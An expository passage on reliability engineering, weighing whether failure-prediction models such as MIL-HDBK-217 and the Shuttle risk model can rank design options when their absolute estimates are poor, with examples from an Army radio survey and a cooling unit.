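Many forecasters accept that their absolute figures are poor but defend the models as a way to compare designs. Peter and colleagues quote a proponent of MIL-HDBK-217 who conceded in 1990 that it "does not do a very good job in an absolute sense". Hamlin argues that a new programme needs a risk model chiefly to identify the largest sources of risk, so that it can spend time and money on reducing them. Boyer (2010) lists similar uses for the Shuttle model, such as comparing valve options or assessing the effect of a late inspection.

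Inaccurate estimates can still rank the options correctly if the errors are similar across them. In the cooling unit, the estimated probability of a shared pump failure is 0.002, and the estimate for a controller failure is 0.001. If both estimates are three times too low, the shared pump failure is still more likely. If only the controller estimate is three times too low, the order reverses and the team would be working on the wrong part.

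The Army's 2013 survey found that handbook predictions could not support comparisons between systems. The predictions for the nine radios did slightly better. They put 24 of 35 pairs in the right order, excluding the tie between D and E, when guessing would get about half right. The radio with the highest prediction turned out to be the second best. But nine products are too few to rule out luck, and vendors D and E made identical predictions for radios whose failure rates turned out to differ by a factor of 12.

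Rankings are harder to defend in the case of the Shuttle. If the true risk before Challenger was five times what engineers could have calculated, about four-fifths of it was missing from any ranking they could have made. The missing risk came mainly from the two failure modes that later killed the crews, so a ranking made at the time would have placed both too low. It could still have helped engineers choose between two valves, because the same omission would have affected both options.

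Some decisions depend on the absolute number. Er cites an analysis of the Comanche helicopter in which missing the predicted availability by one percent could add more than $75 million to lifetime costs. The cooling team's choice of pump seal also depends on it. At the predicted failure probabilities, the better seal costs £4,000 and saves an average of £3,000, so it isn't worth buying. If the true probabilities with and without it are twice as high, the seal reduces failures by the same proportion but saves an average of £6,000, so it is worth buying.
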